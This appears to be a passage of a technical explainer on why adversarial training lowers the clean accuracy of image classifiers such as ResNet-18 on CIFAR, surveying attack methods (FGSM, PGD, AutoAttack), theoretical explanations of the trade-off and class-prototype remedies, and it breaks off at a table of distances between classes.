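# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in adversarial training, and class prototypes as a remedy

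## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and class prototypes

Adversarial training teaches image classifiers to assign an image the same class after small, deliberately chosen changes to it. At each training step, an algorithm perturbs the training images to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the perturbed images. Classifiers trained this way keep a good part of their accuracy under attacks that reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero, but they usually make more mistakes on unmodified images. One family of remedies gives the network a reference vector for each class, called a prototype, and trains it to map images of that class near the vector. This raises the questions of why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unmodified images and whether prototypes restore it.

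### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and in every network they studied they found changes that a person could barely see. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, but a classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the weakness isn't specific to a single trained network.

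Any precise definition has to limit how far the image may change. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put it as follows. A classifier computes a score $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it assigns an image $x$ to the correct class $c$. Another valid image $z$ is then an adversarial example for $x$ if

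$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \leq \epsilon,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two images. The number $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Most work on small colour images measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, which mathematicians write as the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

The usual budget is 8/255. Image files generally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to the range from 0 to 1, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower every red, green and blue value by up to eight stored levels. Eight levels is about 3% of the full range, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 pixel image at once.

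### Computing an attack

Training computes how a network's loss (a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability) would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. These responses form the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, which the software that trains the network can also compute with little computation.

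Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this gradient into an attack that needs a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct class. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient. It raises or lowers each pixel value by the whole budget, whichever would increase the loss. With a budget of 8/255, a stored pixel value of 120 becomes 128 or 112.

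Goodfellow and his co-authors also offered a reason why such small changes suffice. If a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, an attacker who shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. For 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, that is about 96 times the size of an average weight. If the attacker chose the signs at random instead, and the weights were all of similar size, the shifts would mostly cancel and the sum would typically change by less than twice the size of an average weight. This arithmetic is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and his co-authors supposed that deep networks are close enough to linear around a given image for the same thing to happen, but this is open to dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM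 counterpart tend to lie in different linear regions of the network, with more non-linearity along the attack's path than along a random one.

Where the loss bends, a single large step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, in the form

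$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, brings the image back inside the budget. A typical run has ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The attack begins at a random point inside the budget. It then moves each stored value up or down by two levels, resets any value that has strayed more than eight levels from the original, and repeats. Ten steps could otherwise carry a value twenty levels away, so the projection matters.

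The extra steps make PGD a stronger attack than FGSM. One network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture was reasonable on that evidence, but later tests found networks on which plain PGD fails badly.

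### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on unmodified images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In the inner maximisation, an attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that increases the loss most, and in the outer minimisation, the trainer adjusts the network to reduce that loss. If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly and still bring the whole expression close to zero, no permitted perturbation would fool the network on the data used to compute the loss. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so adversarial training in practice lacks this guarantee.

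In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the following procedure to train the networks discussed below. In each training step, the program draws 128 training images and runs ten PGD iterations on each of them against the current network, with the weights frozen. It then feeds the perturbed images through the network, computes the loss against the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The program computes a fresh perturbation each time an image comes up again, because the network has changed since the last one.

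Each update in this procedure treats the perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights, so it isn't obvious that the procedure solves the min-max problem. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies the approach for smooth functions by showing that the gradient computed at the worst-case perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss isn't smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and his co-authors therefore relied on experiment, and saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

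With ten attack steps, each weight update takes about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in standard training. Training on FGSM images instead reduces the computation but can cause a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how, within a few passes through the training data, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above the accuracy on unmodified images. The network has learned to handle little beyond the particular perturbations it was trained on. Fixes include random starting points and adaptive step sizes, but multi-step PGD remains the usual reference method.

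### CIFAR and AutoAttack

Most of the evidence on prototypes and adversarial training comes from two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as cats, dogs, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 is much harder to classify. It has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images per class instead of 5,000.

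Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. The second number depends on how good the attack is, since a weak attack makes any network look robust. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed as a minimum test that needs no tuning, runs four attacks:

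- APGD on the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point it has found.
- Targeted APGD uses the same search with a different loss, one that does not change when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant, and aims in turn at each of nine wrong classes.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that carries the image across the boundary into a wrong class.
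- Square Attack uses no gradients at all: it tries random changes and keeps those that help, looking only at the network's output scores.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks are varied to catch gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients mislead an attack and make the measured robustness too high. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 published models with no random component, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models, the gap exceeded ten percentage points. Robust accuracy measured with PGD alone therefore deserves some suspicion, whatever the defence.

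### How much clean accuracy falls

Zarei Sabzevar and his co-authors trained a ResNet-18 twice on CIFAR-10, once on unmodified images and once adversarially. ResNet-18 is a widely used 18-layer network that is small by current standards. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for both training and testing.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.39% | 0.0% |
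| Adversarial | 83.78% | 48.20% |

Of the 10,000 test images, the network with standard training misclassifies 561 and the adversarially trained network misclassifies 1,622, nearly three times as many. But the adversarially trained network classifies 4,820 images correctly under every attack in the set, while the standard network classifies none correctly under all of them. The adversarially trained network is still far from secure, because AutoAttack makes it misclassify another 3,558 images that it had classified correctly before the attack. On CIFAR-100, the loss of clean accuracy was larger, about 18 percentage points.

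These figures include no spread across repeated runs, but the pattern is old and well replicated. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported that a wider network had 95.2% clean accuracy after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Croce and Hein later attacked a CIFAR-10 model from the same work and measured 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy.

Adversarial training does not lower clean accuracy on every dataset, though. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mix of clean and FGSM images of handwritten digits, the error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Digits are an easy problem and FGSM is a weak attack, so this result provides little evidence about photographs. Still, an explanation of the lost accuracy on CIFAR has to account for how CIFAR differs from digits.

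### Features, heads and prototypes

A classifier of this kind has two parts, a feature extractor and a head. The feature extractor makes up nearly all of the network and turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, which has 512 entries in a standard ResNet-18. The space of all such vectors is called the latent space. The head is the short final step that turns a feature vector into a class.

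Classifiers usually use a linear head. It stores one weight vector $w_j$ for each class $j$, scores the class by the inner product $w_j \cdot f$ with the feature vector $f$, and picks the class with the highest score. Many networks also add a constant to each score.

A class prototype is a vector $c_j$ in the latent space that represents class $j$ and is compared with feature vectors. It may be the average of the class's feature vectors or a parameter learned during training. A distance head assigns an image with feature vector $f$ to the class whose prototype minimizes the distance $\|f - c_j\|$. Prototypes don't require a distance head; Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, for example, also use each prototype as a weight vector of a linear head.

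The two heads can make different predictions even when they use the same vectors. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, the prototype for "cat" is (4, 1), the prototype for "dog" is (1, 1), and an image has the feature vector (1.5, 1).

| Class | Prototype | Inner product with (1.5, 1) | Distance from (1.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 1) | 4 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 7 | 2.5 |
| Dog | (1, 1) | 1 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5 | 0.5 |

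The linear head picks "cat", because 7 is larger than 2.5. The distance head picks "dog", because the feature vector sits almost on top of the dog prototype. The cat prototype wins the inner product largely by being long. Expanding the squared distance makes the reason plain:

$$\|f - c_j\|^2 = \|f\|^2 - 2\,c_j \cdot f + \|c_j\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest value of $c_j \cdot f - \tfrac{1}{2}\|c_j\|^2$. A distance head therefore scores classes as a linear head does, minus a penalty for long prototypes. If all the prototypes have the same length, the penalty is the same for every class and the two heads always predict the same class. A linear head with suitable constants can also draw any boundary in the latent space that a distance head with one prototype per class can draw, so any benefit from prototypes must come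 mostly from how they change the feature extractor during training.

Prototype methods aim for compactness, meaning that the extracted features of one class cluster tightly, and separation, meaning that the classes lie far apart. If cat features cluster around one point and dog features around a distant one, an attacker should have to move a feature vector a long way to change the class, and ordinary images should also be easier to tell apart.

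The picture leaves out the step from image to feature vector. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that an unconstrained network can turn an arbitrarily small change in the image into an arbitrarily large one in the latent space. A wide gap between prototypes doesn't protect the classifier if a change of eight levels per pixel value can move the features across it. A prototype method therefore also needs a way to limit how far the features move, and adversarial training is the most common one.

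## What proofs say about why clean accuracy falls

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the ResNet-18 described above by about 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 18 on CIFAR-100. Several groups have proved that such drops can occur, in mathematical settings much simpler than photographs. In some of these settings, no classifier is both accurate and robust, so more training data would not help. In others, such a classifier exists but training on a finite set of examples does not find it, so more data could help. Researchers have also argued that part of the drop comes from the quantity that adversarial training minimises.

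### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) considers a task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one reliable feature, which equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. If the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier is more accurate on clean inputs when it averages the weak features and ignores the reliable one.

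An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can subtract 0.06 from every weak feature of an input of class +1. Those features then have mean −0.03, like the weak features of class −1, so their average gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

Tsipras and his co-authors prove that every classifier faces this problem, including ones that combine the features in more complicated ways. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$

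$$\text{robust accuracy} \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the fraction equals 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches it.

Under the attack, an input of class +1 whose reliable feature is right looks the same as a clean input of class −1 whose reliable feature is wrong. Inputs with this kind of mismatch make up 95% of the attacked data but 5% of the clean data, which gives the factor of 19. A classifier that relies on the reliable feature gets these inputs right under attack and wrong without one, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

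The proof uses the true distribution of the data, so collecting more examples doesn't change the result. Tsipras and colleagues also show that, for a standard kind of linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features, standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training works as intended in this setting and raises robust accuracy to $p$, but in doing so it lowers clean accuracy to $p$ as well.

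It is harder to say how closely photographs resemble this setting. When Tsipras et al. trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, standard training put weight even on pixels almost unrelated to the class, while adversarial training put weight only on pixels above a certain correlation, which fits the theory. But in the theory the adversarially trained classifier is equally accurate with and without an attack, whereas the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 83.78% to 48.20% under attack. The theory's sharp division between features that an attacker can reverse and one that he can't change doesn't reproduce this drop of about 36 points.

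*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the result informally as a claim that distributions of this kind exist, which fairly describes its scope. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends the result to simplified networks that read a set of labelled examples and then classify a new input. Its data form bell-shaped clouds, and outside one special case, adversarial training with any budget above zero lowers the networks' clean accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

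### Robust error as clean error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity that holds for every classifier $f$ and every dataset:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under the worst permitted perturbation. The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is 100% minus clean accuracy. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to move them across it.

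| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.61% | 94.39% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 16.22% | 35.58% | 51.80% |

The figures follow from the accuracies given earlier. AutoAttack can miss a perturbation that works, so 35.58% is a lower limit.

The identity allows clean and robust error to both be zero, but Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which they conflict. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes as wide as the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.1, there are ten stripes. A classifier that follows them makes no clean errors, but every point lies within 0.1 of a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 has 50% clean error, and its robust error is also 50% because no perturbation changes its prediction.

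This example depends on perturbations that change the correct class. If an attacker moves a point from 0.05 to 0.15, it lands in a +1 stripe, but answering +1 still counts as a mistake in the robust error. Changing each pixel value by eight levels hardly ever turns a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, so this example gives little reason to expect the same conflict on CIFAR.

The decomposition has had more influence through TRADES, the training method that Zhang and his co-authors derived from it. Both errors count mistakes, and a count doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, so TRADES replaces each count with a smooth loss. With two classes, let the score $f(x)$ be positive when the classifier outputs +1 and negative when it outputs −1. Let $\varphi$ be a non-negative, decreasing loss function with $\varphi(0) \geq 1$.

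- *Natural error.* The classifier makes a clean mistake when $f(x)y \leq 0$. In that case $\varphi(f(x)y)$ is at least 1, so the average of this loss is at least as large as the natural error.
- *Boundary error.* If a correctly classified input lies within the budget of the boundary, some permitted $x'$ has a score that is zero or has the opposite sign, so $f(x)f(x') \leq 0$. For any positive number $\lambda$, the largest value of $\varphi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$ within the budget is then at least 1, so the average of these largest values is at least as large as the boundary error.

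Together these give

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) \leq \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi(f(x)y) + \max_{\|x'-x\| \leq \epsilon} \varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\right].$$

Zhang and his co-authors prove a sharper version that measures the robust error against the lowest achievable natural error. For more than two classes they use the cross-entropy loss and move $\lambda$ outside it as a weight, a practical step that goes beyond the theorem. The form now in common use, which Teymourian and colleagues also describe, measures the change in output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two sets of class probabilities agree and grows as they differ:

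$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \text{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\| \leq \epsilon} \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big), \qquad \beta = 1/\lambda.$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the network's class probabilities and CE for the cross-entropy loss on the unmodified image. The KL term doesn't involve the correct label, so it penalises the network for changing its answer within the budget even if the original answer was wrong. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues has a single term, which compares the output on the perturbed image with the correct label.

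The weight $\beta$ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. At zero, TRADES is standard training. When $\beta$ is very large, the loss favours a network that gives every image the same answer, since such a network makes the KL term zero. Between these extremes, Zhang and his co-authors trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different weights and tested them with 20 steps of PGD:

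| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by about 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 1 point and lowered clean accuracy by 2. On handwritten digits, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. Each trade-off is for one method with one network and one training set, and another method could do better on both clean and robust accuracy.

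*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) builds on a related result, that adversarial training is equivalent to standard training plus a penalty on how much the classifier's answer varies within the perturbation budget. It questions whether that penalty has to reduce accuracy, and estimates how closely robust classifiers match the accurate one geometrically. The estimates cover perturbations in any norm and training on finite samples.

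### Robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a setting in which a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Every input of class $y$ equals $y\theta^*$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ features, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector of length $\sqrt{d}$. The ideal classifier outputs the sign of the inner product of the input with $\theta^*$. The learner has to estimate $\theta^*$ from labelled examples.

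If the noise is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. A number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough for 99% robust accuracy, unless the budget is very small. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm can reach robust accuracy this high with far fewer examples. At the highest permitted noise level, and with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error is close to one half, about what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

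A numerical example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose there are 10,000 features, the entries of $\theta^*$ are all +1 or −1, the noise has standard deviation 5, and the budget is 0.5. The learner multiplies one example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input of class +1, $\theta^*$ contributes about 10,000 to the score. The noise mostly cancels and typically changes the score by about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

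The attacker can lower the score by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Because the weights are noisy, their average absolute value is about 4, so the attacker can lower the score by about 20,000, enough to reverse the answer. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to 1. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 5,800, and the answer stays the same. Noise in the weights largely cancels on clean inputs, but the attacker can use all of it to lower the score.

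Schmidt and his co-authors also suggest why handwritten digits are so much easier than CIFAR. They analyse a setting in which every feature is +1 or −1, because most pixels in images of digits are close to black or white. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 removes any small perturbation, so one example is again enough. Colour photographs have too many intermediate values for this to work.

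This theory explains low robust accuracy better than it explains the loss of clean accuracy. In the example above, the classifier built from 25 examples is more accurate on clean inputs than the one built from a single example, so clean accuracy doesn't have to fall. The theory does help explain the 36-point drop that the setting of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't reproduce. When Schmidt and his co-authors trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, it fitted the training images even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on attacked training images.

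### How correct extra data can raise clean error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how limited data can also raise clean error. It uses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. The data contain no noise, so the true weights fit every example exactly. There are more weights than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Large neural networks are loosely similar, because many different settings of their weights fit the training images.

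Their simplest example has three weights. Suppose the true weights are (4, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Its target value fixes the third weight at 1 but doesn't constrain the other two, so the learner sets them to zero and gets (0, 0, 1). Adding a second input, (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 4 requires the first two weights to add up to 4. The smallest weights that satisfy this are 2 and 2, so the new estimate is (2, 2, 1).

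The first weight has improved, since it was off by 4 and is now off by 2. The second weight was exactly right and is now off by 2. Whether predictions get better or worse depends on how much each feature varies in typical inputs. If the mean square is 1 for the first feature and 10 for the second, and the two are uncorrelated, the clean squared error rises from $1 \times 4^2 = 16$ to $1 \times 2^2 + 10 \times 2^2 = 44$. If both mean squares are 1, it falls from 16 to 8. In general, with mean squares $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and true weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the extra input does harm exactly when

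$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

Raghunathan and colleagues prove a general formula that covers any extra inputs with correct targets, including small perturbations as well as larger changes like the one from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0). They also list conditions under which the extra data can't raise clean error, such as when all features vary equally and independently, or when the training data and the extra data together determine every weight, which will happen once the data are varied enough.

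Clean accuracy falls here because the learner's preference for small weights does not match the directions in which real inputs vary. Unlabelled inputs show those directions. Raghunathan and her co-authors prove that, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, a method called robust self-training removes the conflict in this regression setting. In the example, picking the fit that changes predictions on typical inputs the least gives a first weight of about 3.6 and a second of about 0.4, with a clean error of about 1.5.

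A proof about regression with the smallest possible weights doesn't carry over to a ResNet-18 classifying photographs, but it suggests that the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and her co-authors observed this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and his co-authors had seen a seemingly opposite pattern. With very few training images, adversarial training helped clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, and it began to hurt only as they added more. Both results could be parts of the same curve. In simultaneous work cited by Raghunathan and her co-authors, Min and colleagues proved that for small enough perturbations the gap first grows with more data, then shrinks, and vanishes in the limit.

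### Robust error and the probabilities of classes

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trace part of the conflict to the training objective. Some images are ambiguous, and the ideal output for them is a set of probabilities. Suppose the correct probability of "cat" is 0.9 for an image $x$ and 0.6 for a slightly different image $x'$ within the budget. The best answer is "cat" for both. But the usual robust error compares the network's output at $x'$ with the correct probabilities at $x$. The target at $x'$ is therefore 0.9 when $x$ is the starting image, and the target at $x$ is 0.6 when $x'$ is the starting image. A network that gives the correct probability for each image is penalized on both, and one that gives the same intermediate value everywhere can score better.

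Pang and colleagues propose to compare the output at $x'$ with the correct probabilities at $x'$. Writing $p(\cdot \mid x)$ for the correct probabilities and $q(\cdot \mid x)$ for the network's output, the two definitions are

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x')\big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x')\big)\right].$$

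SCORE (self-consistent robust error) is zero for a network that outputs the correct probabilities everywhere. In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 examples, a small network came close to the correct probabilities when trained on SCORE, but not when trained on the usual robust error.

Nobody knows the correct probabilities for photographs, so SCORE is not something that a program can minimise directly. Pang and his co-authors get around this by replacing the KL divergence with a true distance $D$. The triangle inequality then gives

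$$\left|\mathcal{R}_{\text{usual}} - C\right| \leq \mathcal{R}_{\text{SCORE}} \leq \mathcal{R}_{\text{usual}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x), p(\cdot \mid x')\big)\right].$$

The constant $C$ measures how much the correct probabilities change within the budget. Lowering the usual robust error helps at first, because it lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once the usual error drops below $C$, lowering it further raises the lower limit on SCORE, and the network becomes smoother than the data. In another one-dimensional test, where $C$ was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the usual error fell to about that value.

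The gains on photographs were modest. Training with plain distances worked poorly, so Pang and his co-authors used the squared error between the two sets of probabilities, with a cap on the loss. Averaged over five runs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 81.47% to 83.75%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.57%. For ordinary adversarial training, clean accuracy rose from 82.46% to 82.80% and robust accuracy from 48.39% to 49.63%. A ResNet-18 with standard training reaches about 94% clean accuracy, so most of the loss in clean accuracy remained. Squared error only approximates the goal of SCORE, so these results don't show the full effect of the definition.

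The new definition applies to training and leaves the usual test of robust accuracy unchanged. Pang and his co-authors assume that the most probable class stays the same within the perturbation budget, even if its probability changes. Under that assumption, both definitions count the same answers as wrong. They also accept that a conflict can remain when training data are limited.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the network's internal layers. They want the final label to stay fixed within the budget while the internal features shift in proportion to the perturbation. They describe this as a guiding concept and train with a substitute for it. In support, they extend the Gaussian setting of Schmidt and colleagues and state that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ can close the gap between standard and robust learning. That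 theorem assumes new, independent examples. Wang and colleagues note that such methods in practice use altered copies of the training images, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Which explanations can hold together

| Source | Main assumption | Type of cause | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | The attacker can reverse features needed for high accuracy | Unavoidable | Clean accuracy still falls |
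| Zhang and colleagues (stripes) | The correct class changes within the budget | Unavoidable | Clean accuracy still falls |
| Schmidt and colleagues | An accurate and robust classifier exists | Limited data | Robust accuracy recovers |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Perturbed inputs keep their correct targets | Limited data | The loss disappears |
| Pang and colleagues | Class probabilities change within the budget, but the top class doesn't | Definition | The loss remains unless training uses SCORE |

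The decomposition of Zhang and colleagues is compatible with every row, since it is true of any classifier.

The limited-data and definition explanations are compatible, and both could contribute to the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR. The unavoidable and limited-data explanations can't each account for the whole loss on one dataset, because they rest on opposite assumptions. In the setting of Tsipras and colleagues, a permitted perturbation changes which class the features indicate, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues assume that it never changes the class probabilities. Real data could still be a mixture, with a few images that are ambiguous within the perturbation budget and many that aren't. More data would then reduce the loss without removing it.

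SCORE would not restore accuracy in the setting of Tsipras and colleagues. The classifier with the correct probabilities has the best possible SCORE there, but the attacker makes it give the wrong answer almost every time. This is because the attack can change the most likely class, and SCORE and standard robust error agree on which answers are wrong only when that class stays the same.

Raghunathan and her co-authors argue that the drop in clean accuracy is avoidable, because people classify an image equally well with and without a perturbation they can't see, so an accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and his co-authors had already pointed out that people do worse than networks on some image benchmarks, possibly because networks also use fragile features that people ignore. Both points can be right, since a robust classifier as good as a person may exist even if the last few points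 of a network's accuracy come from fragile features.

Clean accuracy may also fall because the network is too simple. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* describes Nakkiran's proposal that robust classifiers exist but are more complex than accurate ones, so a network that is too simple must give up accuracy to become robust. Raghunathan and her co-authors doubt this, since deep networks can fit even random labels. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that fit its CIFAR-10 training images under attack, which supports this doubt, but being robust on every image of the same kind may take more capacity than robustly fitting 50,000 of them.

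Much of the disagreement depends on how far apart the classes are in the data, which researchers have measured on real datasets. Suppose that any two images of different classes differ by more than twice the budget in at least one pixel value. No perturbed image can then be within the budget of images from two classes, so a classifier that gives each perturbed image the class of its original is perfectly accurate and robust. The class of every image is also certain and stable within the budget, which makes $C$ zero and removes the conflict that Pang and colleagues describe. Any loss of clean accuracy on such data would have to come from limited data, the network or its training.

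## What controlled experiments say about the cause

Researchers have tested these explanations by measuring the distance between images of different classes, and by changing one factor in adversarial training, such as the number of images or the size of the perturbations, to see whether clean accuracy recovers.

### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, took every training and test image in four datasets and searched for the nearest training image with a different label. Distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value, as it is for the perturbation budget, and the table gives both in stored levels. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs from some classes of ImageNet, a big image collection.

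| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

If an attacker moved each image in the closest CIFAR-10 pair eight levels towards the other, the two would still differ by 38 levels. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, because one photograph appears twice with different labels and another is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet has a handful of similar cases.

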